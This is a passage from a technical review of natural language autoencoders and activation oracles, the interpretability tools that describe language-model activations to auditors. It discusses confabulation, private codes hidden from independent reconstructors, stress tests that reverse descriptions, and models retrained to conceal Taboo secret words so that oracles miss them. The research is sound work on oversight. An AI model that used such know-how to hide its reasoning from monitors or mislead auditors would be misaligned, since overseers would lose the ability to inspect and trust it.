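Dingeto also looked for the swapped labels directly, using tiny language models trained on made-up stories. Each story fills five slots in a template, in this order: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from between the third and fourth slots, so Dingeto could tell exactly whether each description was true.

In one story, Mia is in the forest with a compass. The NLA described her as at the market with a mirror, and then painting. The description scored 0.94. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, although all three were false and the story had not yet mentioned an activity. Changing "Mia", the only true detail, lowered it by just 0.01.

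Dingeto calls false wording of this kind a private code if only the NLA's own reconstructor can use it. To test for such codes, Dingeto trained a separate reconstructor that had never seen the NLA's output. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded slots were grounded, compared with 8% to 23% with the separate one. True claims stayed grounded with both, so the separate reconstructor was not simply worse. Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, without any reward for secrecy.

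CycleGAN, an image-translation network from 2017, is an older precedent. It was trained to convert pictures to another style and back, and it learned to hide information in the converted pictures.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in the NLAs for Claude. But their tests changed the wording and kept the meaning, so a code that uses "market" for "forest" could survive a paraphrase or a translation. However, the stories have a small fixed vocabulary that makes such codes easy to learn, and nobody has shown that such codes are common in NLAs for large models.

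### Identifying a state and explaining it

These tests all concern claims about the text, but auditors mostly want to know what the model is doing with it. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is an even weaker check on claims about what the model is doing. They imagine an activation described as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The part about the words identifies the activation, and the reconstructor may need nothing else. The part about softening bad news explains what the activation does. Replacing that explanation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

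They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, which had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suspected that the model first represented Texas and then used it to find Austin. They replaced the feature for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model would probably not have given that answer if the explanation had been wrong. A reconstructor could rebuild the activation equally well from "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", although only the first phrase hints at how the model reached its answer.

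Experiments with edited descriptions, however, show that what a description says about a plan or a reward can affect the rebuilt activation, and through it the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often.

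Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the evidence came from changing the model's activations and observing its answers, and that the reconstruction score alone would not have been enough. They add that the second test does not show whether the activation was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, since the edit could have had the same effect in each case.

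### Training makes descriptions more useful and less accurate

An NLA can become more informative while becoming less truthful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured informativeness and truthfulness separately. They retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with the standard method, and used another language model as a judge.

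Lek and colleagues measured usefulness by having the judge answer questions about a text from its description alone. The hardest questions were about pairs of similar texts, such as who lent the book in "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the judge gave to the right answer when it saw the text's own description and when it saw the other text's description. After the warm start, the text's own description typically made the right answer about two to three times as probable. Within a few hundred training steps, this rose to between three and eleven times.

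Over the same training, more of the claims became false or unsupported by the text, and the writing got worse. Lek and colleagues combined these two problems into one index, whose correlation with FVE was 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so this does not prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Lek and colleagues leave open whether confabulation has to rise as reconstruction improves, and in the NLAs for Claude it did not.

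A description can be useful even when it is wrong. According to the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. One description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader could tell from it that the text gives a person's real name, but would get the name wrong. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The judge could still use the same descriptions to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

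### Training the explained model to be readable

Dingeto's solution leaves the NLA as it is and changes the explained model. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during training. They have to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to make this possible:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_\phi\big(h(\theta),\, y\big)$$

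Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, $\theta$ are the model's weights, $\phi$ are the predictors' weights, $h$ is the activation, $y$ is the set of chosen facts, and $w$ sets the balance. The facts come from the text rather than from an NLA, so there is no description in which a code could develop.

Dingeto first tried two simpler remedies. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims changed how it arranged its sentences but did not make more claims grounded. Training the model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions removed information from the activations.

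On the made-up stories, new NLAs with RECAP stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, no codes appeared in five runs, and the model's predictions were barely worse. The results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, where the chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had occurred recently. Of the words the verbalizer named, 44% had occurred recently, compared with 6% without RECAP, but it still missed most of the words that had. A probe did much better, telling the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Even when an adversary edited descriptions to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe detected most of the false claims.

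For real text, then, RECAP mainly provides a good probe for checking the verbalizer. The protection covers only the chosen facts. For other words, the probe was no better than without RECAP. After 250 steps of further training without the extra predictors, the AUC for the chosen words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84. RECAP shows what an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. Replacing activations in the RECAP model barely changed its behaviour.

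A more basic problem for audits is that someone has to choose the facts in advance and know the right answers during training. NLAs were appealing because they require neither, and an auditor looking for a hidden motive usually has no such list of facts.

### Changing what the NLA is rewarded for

The reward could also include a direct check of the facts, as *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* does for names and numbers. That check made the names more accurate without lowering the FVE, so the false names were not needed for reconstruction. Because the check relies on exact matches in the text, it cannot be extended to claims about what the model is thinking.

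Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task itself. They show that the standard reward ignores some true information. Suppose that $H$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, and that the reconstructor must return a vector $u$ of length 1. Then $\|H - u\|^2 = 2 - 2\,H\cdot u$, and the lowest average error for a description $z$ is

$$\min_{\|u\|=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|H-u\|^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

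where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of all the activations that lead to that description. Nothing else about those activations affects the reward.

For example, let $H$ point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average to zero, just as all four do, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

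Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose $H$ points right, to $(1, 0)$, and the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without a description, the best guess is about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a squared error of 0.5. The word "horizontal" rules out the upward direction, so the error falls almost to zero.

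The reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\big\|^2\, d\lambda$$

where $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. Up to a term that does not depend on the description, this is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the description. In the example, "horizontal" raises the reward by about $\log 2$, because it halves the number of possibilities.

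The table compares the two kinds of NLA. Classification is the judge's accuracy on 12 sets of questions about the text. Behaviour is the judge's score for predicting whether the explained model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. False claims include unsupported ones.

| Explained model | Training | Classification | Behaviour | False claims | Writing defects per description |
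|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer false claims for all three models and was about as useful, although it was somewhat worse at predicting behaviour for two of the models. Most of its claims were still false. The share of false claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the new reward mainly prevents the increase that standard training causes. Lek and colleagues caution that they relied on automated judges, and that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward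 alone.

Flow-NLA's reward can credit true information that the old reward did not, but it still does not check claims against the facts. If the verbalizer labelled every text about dogs as a text about baking, and the reconstructor had learned the swap, the reward would be the same as for the correct labels.

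## Do the results on altered inputs carry over to verbalizers?

To give an image a false saliency map, Dombrowski and colleagues had to keep the network's output nearly constant, bring the map close to a chosen target, and keep the change to the image too small to see. These conditions are harder to state for a verbalizer. Someone could change either the text the explained model processes or the activation itself. The output is text instead of class scores. Nobody looks at activations, so "too small to see" has no direct counterpart.

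### Two networks instead of one

A saliency map is a fixed formula applied to the explained model. If a tiny change to the image transforms the map, the cause is in that model, and the Hessian and curvature results describe how abruptly its slopes change. A description depends on two networks:

$$h = f_\ell(s), \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

A verbalizer describes an activation taken from one layer of the explained model. A small change to the text can change the description because the model up to that layer is sensitive, because the verbalizer is sensitive, or both. The curvature bound applies to the gradient of a class score, so it covers neither case. Smoothing the explained model, which made saliency maps more stable, would not remove the verbalizer's sensitivity.

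The verbalizer also writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it, so a slight change in the probability of an early word can lead to a different paragraph. Because NLAs sample their words, the paragraph can differ even when the activation stays the same.

Activation oracles and NLAs both rescale an activation to a standard length, so only its direction can affect the description. Changing the activation's length may still affect what the explained model does next, without changing the description.

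### Room for changes that do not affect the answer

In the simple model of a saliency attack, the effect of many tiny changes grew with $\sqrt{d}$, which was about 388 for an ImageNet picture. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, and for ten such activations together it is about 202. A verbalizer's input therefore has enough dimensions for small changes to add up. But the calculation assumes that an attacker can adjust every number separately, which is true only for someone who can set activations directly.

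An activation also contains much more information than the model needs to predict the next word. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the next word depends only on the first. The activations $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ lead to the same next word. But if the second number records whether the user writes formally, an accurate verbalizer should describe the two activations differently.

Real activations contain a lot of such information. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, 2026) build on a proof that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. In three small language models, they recovered whole prompts from the activations at each token. They tried possible first tokens until one produced the recorded activation, then did the same for each later token. Many different prompts lead to the same answer, so the answer cannot depend on all of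 this information.

A verbalizer's training covers only a small part of activation space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizers on activations from the last token of randomly shortened text passages, all from one layer. This training does not determine what a verbalizer should write about a very different activation, but the verbalizer will usually still write something fluent.

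In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to label the features of a sparse autoencoder from their directions alone, then reversed some of the directions. Standard sparse autoencoders do not use a feature's negative direction for the opposite concept, so the reversed directions had no obvious correct label. The verbalizer labelled the reverse of "lessons learned" as "lesson plan", and the reverse of "accessing information or services" as "to do". Meng and colleagues found that pairs of features with similar labels also had similar labels after reversal, and suggest that the verbalizer captures how meaning varies with direction. But these are selected examples, and nobody has independently established what the reversed directions mean.

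### Changing the prompt

Anyone who supplies an image can adjust each pixel slightly. An outsider can change a language model's activations only through text, and replacing a token makes them jump from one set of values to another, so the outsider cannot choose a direction in activation space and take a small step along it.

Changing the input text alone can still mislead a tool that interprets activations, as Li, Srinivas and colleagues showed with single-token attacks on sparse autoencoders. A verbalizer might be less sensitive to such changes than a sparse autoencoder because it has no sharp cut-off for active features, or more sensitive because it generates long passages.

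Changing an activation through text also tends to change the output. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rewording a set of science questions without changing their meaning changed the log-probability of an answer by an average of 2.49 in Qwen1.5-4B, a factor of about 12 in the probability. Removing the difference between the two wordings' activations lowered the average change to 1.66 when done at a quarter of the model's depth, 1.06 at half, and 0.73 at three quarters. The differences in activations therefore cause much of the change in the answer's probability, so an attacker who works through text may struggle to change the activations substantially while keeping the probabilities the same.

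A fair test of stability would change the prompt but not what the verbalizer is supposed to report. The Taboo game comes close, because the right answer depends only on the secret word, not on the prompt or the question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 100 prompts and three wordings of the question for each word. The Qwen3-8B oracle was right in 83% of cases for "moon", the easiest word, but in only 12% for "rock". Some of the failures may be correct readings of activations that did not contain the word, because a model need not represent its secret equally strongly for every prompt.

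For evaluation awareness, the right answer is unknown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, and the NLA then detected evaluation awareness less often. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but they point out that the rewriting would affect a state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark format in the same way as a belief about being tested.

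### What "the same prediction" could mean

An altered image has to preserve only one set of class scores, but an activation in a language model affects every higher layer at its token and, through attention, the processing of later tokens. A change that preserves the next word can still alter the text several sentences later.

In the rhyming experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, changing the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" produced some odd endings, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, or that the reconstructed activation was imperfect.

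This limits what someone can change without a visible effect, but less so near the end of a response. Once the model has given its answer, changing a later activation cannot affect that answer, so an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the altered activation still means the same thing.

The loosest standard for "the same prediction" is the same final answer, such as the same option in a multiple-choice question. A stricter standard is an identical response. If each token independently had a 99% chance of staying the same, a 500-token response would stay identical less than 1% of the time. The strictest standard compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens $w$ at every position $t$:

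$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\,\log\frac{p_t(w)}{p'_t(w)}$$

where $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are the probabilities before and after the change, computed on the same text. $D$ is zero only if all the probabilities are the same. Even harmless rewording would usually fail this test.

Responses with the same final answer can also differ in whether the model changed its answer along the way. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses and driving in 10.

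Jo gave an activation oracle the activations from just before the recommendation and asked whether the model was going to choose walking or driving. The oracle answered "walk" for five of the six "drive" responses that Jo examined. These answers are wrong as predictions of the final recommendation, but they may be right about the model's state at that point. Nine of the ten "drive" answers came after extended reasoning, and Jo suggests that the model leaned towards walking by default and corrected itself late. Six responses to one question are too few to confirm this, but they show that a tester has to decide whether a description should match the model's state at a particular token or its eventual answer.

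### The stress test and the objection to it

In a preliminary stress test of a released verbalizer for a Qwen model, altering the activations reversed the verbalizer's descriptions but almost never changed the model's answer. A reader asked how the tester could know that no ordinary prompt would produce such activations. If an ordinary prompt could produce them, the new descriptions may have been right.

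The tester's reply, that the answer had not changed, does not resolve the problem because an activation can change without affecting the answer. In the pirate experiment by Jakkli and colleagues, for example, the oracle reported a real change even though the model's text hardly changed.

Mishra and colleagues provide evidence on whether prompts can produce altered activations. They studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations at every token. A model accepts prompts only up to a certain length, so finitely many prompts are possible, and they produce finitely many points in activation space. Between these points there is a continuous space of activations that no prompt produces.

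Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered activation almost surely falls in this space. The result holds for random steering vectors and for the usual kind, the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts. An experimenter can choose a vector that forces an exact match at one token, but the activations then almost surely differ at the next.

They also searched for matching prompts in three models with up to about a billion parameters, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. The search failed at the first token every time. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model then responded as it would without steering.

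If the same reasoning applies to the stress test, it is very unlikely that any ordinary prompt could produce exactly the altered activation. But the proof also covers shifts far too small to affect a description, so the lack of an exact match does not make a description wrong. The objection depends on whether some prompt produces a similar enough activation, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

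Finding that the closest prompt is the original would not settle the matter either. In their experiments, steering changed the model's behaviour even though the closest prompt was usually the original, so a description that mentioned the new behaviour would have been right.

The objection also affects who could exploit such a weakness. If no prompt produces an activation close enough to the altered one, only someone with access to the model's internals can exploit the weakness. If a prompt does, the verbalizer is describing a state that the model can reach in ordinary use, and the description may be accurate, though NLAs make many false claims even then. The stress test shows that the model's answer does not determine the description. Showing that the new description was false would require separate evidence about what the altered activation represents.

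### Changing the question or the settings

A description can also change when the activation stays the same. NLAs use a fixed prompt and a fixed scaling of the activation, but the user of an oracle writes a new question each time.

Jo tested how much the question matters, using 16 responses in which Qwen3-8B recommended walking. The oracle received activations from text that began with the recommendation, so it could have succeeded just by recovering the word "walk".

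| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 of 16 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 of 16 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 of 16 |

Changing how many activations the oracle received made almost no difference on the first question, which it answered correctly three times at most. Jo suspects that this question was too unlike the oracle's training data. An auditor who asked only that question might have concluded that the activations did not contain the answer.

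When a question names the options, the oracle picks one even if neither applies. Jo asked the third question about activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and computer code, and 19 of the 23 clear answers were "drive". The oracle's "walk" answers are therefore more informative than its "drive" answers. Without this check, a user could mistake the oracle's bias toward "drive" for a finding about the model.

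Torrielli and colleagues compared free answers with a forced choice among the 20 secret words. They also injected the activation into the oracle at 0.5 to 1.5 times the default strength and measured whether answers that stayed the same across strengths were more likely to be correct (an AUC of 0.5 is chance).

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | AUC of stability across strengths |
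|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.763 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.725 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.495 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.682 |

Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle often wrote a generic word such as "secret", sometimes copied from the question. In about a third to a half of these cases, the oracle picked the right word in the forced choice, so the activation contained information that the free answer left out. But a forced choice only works if the auditor can list the candidates in advance.

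Checking whether an answer stayed the same across strengths helped flag wrong answers for three of the oracles, but not for Gemma-2-9B. Many wrong answers also stayed the same, so the share of stable answers was much higher than the share of correct ones.

The choice of layer can matter even more. Torrielli and colleagues report that the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through the model and 6% accurate with activations from halfway, although it had been trained on both layers. As Šekrst and Geld point out, each of the NLAs for Claude covers only one layer, so its users cannot make this comparison.

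A software fault can also change the activations. With one implementation of attention, Torrielli and colleagues recorded activations from Qwen3.6-27B that pointed about 14 to 30 degrees away from the reference activations. The model still generated the same text, because the fault affected only the separate pass that records activations. The team used a different implementation for its experiments and does not report how the fault would have changed the oracle's answers.

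Meng and colleagues got much more stable results. They used another language model to judge whether their verbalizer's labels agreed with existing labels for the same features. On their broadest test set, the agreement rate stayed between 52.2% and 53.7% across five versions of the prompt. It stayed between 50.6% and 53.6% for injection strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, but dropped to 18.9% at 0.01.

However, a new verbalizer was trained for each version of the prompt and each strength, then tested with the same setting. The results show that a developer can choose among many settings before training, but not that a finished verbalizer will still work if the setting changes. The labels for individual features could also differ between settings even when the averages are similar.

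## Do the results on retrained models carry over to verbalizers?

When Heo and colleagues and Anders and colleagues retrained classifiers to give misleading saliency maps, they computed each new map from the retrained classifier itself. A gradient map is a formula, so it always uses the current weights. A verbalizer has weights of its own, which it learned from the activations of one model. If a developer later retrains that model from $f$ to $f'$, the two kinds of explanation are

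$$\nabla f'(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_f\big(f'_\ell(s)\big)$$

where $V_f$ is a verbalizer trained on $f$, and $f'_\ell(s)$ is the retrained model's activation for the text $s$ at layer $\ell$.

An out-of-date verbalizer may therefore leave out something the retrained model has learned. This can happen even if the developer is honest and has never thought about verbalizers. The retraining may also have changed what a verbalizer can read from the activations, which is closer to what Heo and colleagues did to saliency maps.

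### An unchanged verbalizer on retrained models

A secret that a model learned in training is a useful test of a verbalizer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that an activation carries no more information than the transcript about any fact that the transcript determines. The transcript doesn't determine a secret stored only in the weights, so a verbalizer could reveal information to an auditor that isn't in the transcript.

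In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models on three retrained copies of each model. The copies play Taboo, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the secret word. Without changing the NLAs, the researchers generated a description at every token of 384 transcripts and counted how many descriptions contained the secret word.

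| Explained model | Own word, all tokens | Own word, shared text | Another copy's word, shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The last two columns cover only the user's message and its formatting, which are the same for all three copies of a model and contain none of the secret words. Text inversion therefore cannot explain why the descriptions differ. At one token of a question about the secret word, the description from the NLA for Gemma-3-12B was about moon trivia, word associations for "ship", or vocabulary for snow and weather, depending on which copy had processed the question. Descriptions from the NLA for Llama-3.3-70B included the secret word more often at tokens in the user's message (21%) than at tokens in the model's reply (15%),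 so the NLA did not depend on the hints in the reply.

The test is easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice it among descriptions that mostly don't mention it. Descriptions are also slow to generate, so an auditor may read only some of them. An auditor who read descriptions for a random 5% of the tokens, about four per transcript, would find a relevant one in only 59% as many transcripts as an auditor who read them all. Choosing tokens by their place in the chat format raised this to 96%, but Torrielli and colleagues had trained that selection method on transcripts with known secrets.

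### How much retraining an NLA tolerates

These copies differ only slightly from the originals, since each was made by training a small set of additional weights on one narrow task. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well the same four NLAs rebuild the activations of 20 Taboo copies per model and of five other retrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They also measured how far retraining had moved each activation:

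$$\text{shift} = \frac{\|h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{\text{old}} - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the original and retrained models' activations at the same token of the same prompt, scaled to the same length. The denominator is the usual spread of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 1 means retraining moved the activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts usually are from their average. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE for the Taboo copies.

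| Explained model | Shift, Taboo prompts | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

For three of the models, the NLA rebuilt the copies' activations about as well as the original's. FVE fell much more for Llama-3.3-70B, partly because its activations moved further and partly because its NLA lost more FVE for the same amount of movement. The largest failure was on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 that its developer trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, where the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was no longer usable. NLAs remain largely untested on models whose further training falls between a light adaptation and trillions of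 tokens.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring the shift before reusing an NLA, as a check that takes little compute. The check can warn that activations have moved outside the range the NLA was trained on, but it can't show whether the descriptions will mention what is new. The FVE rose for the Qwen copies, possibly because retraining made their activations easier to reconstruct. The rise can hardly mean that the NLA describes these activations better than those of the model it was trained on. The NLA for Llama-3.3-70B lost a lot of FVE on Taboo prompts but still named the secret word at one token in seven.

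### Describing the difference between two models

An auditor who also has the original model can run both models on the same prompt and give the verbalizer the difference between their activations, $h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}$. The subtraction cancels what the activations have in common and leaves mostly what retraining changed. Karvonen and colleagues did this with activation oracles, but an NLA trains only on complete activations, so a difference is unlike its training inputs.

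Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore first tested whether NLAs respond sensibly to arithmetic on activations. They used word analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", computed

$$h(\text{Greece}) - h(\text{Athens}) + h(\text{Baghdad})$$

and checked whether the description mentioned Iraq. Over about 30,000 combinations, the descriptions named the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. "Baghdad" might bring up Iraq without any arithmetic, so the researchers also looked only at analogies in which the third word alone never produced the answer. The rate was still 77% to 82%.

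They then compared each of the 20 Taboo copies with its original model on 20 neutral prompts, such as a request for a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse. They generated four descriptions of each difference and counted a success if any of them contained the secret word. The NLAs recovered the word for most copies, but the success rate depended heavily on the token. It was mostly below 30% within the user's prompt and highest at the tokens before that, in the fixed system prompt and its surrounding formatting.

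An auditor could therefore find the word before the retrained model has written anything. However, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the tokens before the user's prompt have the same activations for all 20 prompts. A word that turns up at one of those tokens for every prompt is only one piece of evidence.

As a control, the researchers checked how often each copy's descriptions contained the other copies' secret words. Most words rarely appeared this way, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for copies with a different secret. "Song" also often appeared when it wasn't the secret. An auditor who looked at only one model could have confidently reported "book" as the secret word, and would have needed descriptions of other retrained copies to discover the mistake.

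Broader changes were harder to identify. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, retrained to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports. An AI agent had to work out what the retraining had done, and received a grade from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with NLA descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a method that combines several simpler ways of reading activation differences. An agent that could only send up to five prompts to the original and retrained models averaged 1.80. The NLA descriptions usually opened with a text's genre and format and mentioned its subject, such as investing, only in passing, so the agent mistook the recurring format labels for the main finding.

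### Retraining the verbalizer along with the model

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that replacing an outdated verbalizer with one trained on the retrained model can make matters worse. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each conceal one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained a separate activation oracle on the activations of each copy, and another on those of the original model. All the oracles started from Qwen3-8B and had the same training questions, so only the source of the activations differed.

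The table shows how often each kind of oracle found the word that a model conceals while giving helpful hints. The last column also counts close associations, such as "tree" for "leaf".

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or close association |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy concealing a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy concealing the same word | 35% | 51% |

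An oracle trained on the audited model was therefore the worst at finding its secret word. The problem was largely specific to that word. When Bersia and Gaintseva tested models that concealed both "leaf" and "moon", the oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracles did the reverse. For models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

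The word still seemed to be present inside the oracle. When the explained model was giving hints, a probe on one of the oracle's last layers identified the word about 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the oracle trained on the original model and 20% for guessing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers trained and tested the probe on activations from the same few models, so it may have learned to recognise each model by some other trace. A second experiment avoided this problem by undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 alone. This made the correct word more probable again, so the information must have reached the oracle, and its training had stopped it from giving the answer.

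A trace of "leaf" was plausibly present in the activations throughout the oracle's training but almost never helped to answer the questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The oracle was often confident even when it was wrong, so an auditor could not rely on low confidence as a warning.

Bersia and Gaintseva did not test NLAs, but there is reason to expect a similar problem. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence about Carthage, which was the same for every activation and so earned no reward. An NLA would likewise earn no reward for naming a secret that leaves the same trace in every activation. It should more easily keep mentioning a secret that matters only in certain situations. For example, the NLA that started as a copy of the reward-exploiting Claude Haiku 3.5 still mentioned that model's bias towards chocolate.

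Training a verbalizer on other models whose secrets are known improved results. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained two NLAs further on activation differences from copies with six secret words, mixed with word analogies, and added a reward for naming the right word. They then tested them on copies with seven other words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still almost never found the words it had rarely found before training. Training also made the Qwen NLA wrongly name "snow" in up to 12.6% of the descriptions for a copy with a different secret.

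In the Taboo experiments, an auditor does better with an oracle trained before the model learned to conceal something than with one trained afterwards. An auditor can use this approach only if somebody kept the earlier model or an oracle trained on it. The approach also assumes that the earlier model had nothing to conceal.

### When retraining affects what a verbalizer can read

In all these experiments, the models had learned to keep a word out of their replies, but not out of their activations. The success of an unchanged NLA on them is therefore weak evidence of whether it would work on a model whose training also affects how readable its activations are. Training can have that effect, since Dingeto's RECAP made chosen facts easier to read from a model's activations.

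In a small preliminary test, a verbalizer recovered a concealed word much less often after a different kind of retraining, but the behaviour the model was supposed to learn also became weaker. There are at least two possible explanations. The model may still have relied on the word in a form the verbalizer could not decode, which would parallel the manipulated saliency maps. The model may also have partly failed to learn the word, in which case the lower recovery rate would accurately reflect what it had learned.

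Heo and colleagues faced the same question about their retrained classifiers, but they showed that accuracy had barely fallen and that the networks still seemed to depend on the same pixels. A comparable result for a verbalizer would need a model that plays the game as well as it did before retraining, and evidence from another method that it still uses the word.

### Is there a counterpart to the off-manifold argument?

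The theorem of Anders and colleagues works because a gradient explanation includes slopes in directions in which real data never vary. The same reasoning applies to the part of a language model above the layer that a verbalizer reads. If an activation has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $h_2$ is zero for every prompt, then a model whose upper layers compute $h_1$ and one whose upper layers compute $h_1 + 5h_2$ give the same outputs but have different gradients. A verbalizer receives only the activation, which is $(h_1, 0)$ in both models, so the difference in gradients can't affect its description.

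Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, show that the distinction matters for tools that read language models. They studied the J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation into a list of tokens, but it first multiplies the activation by an average derivative:

$$U\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right] h_\ell$$

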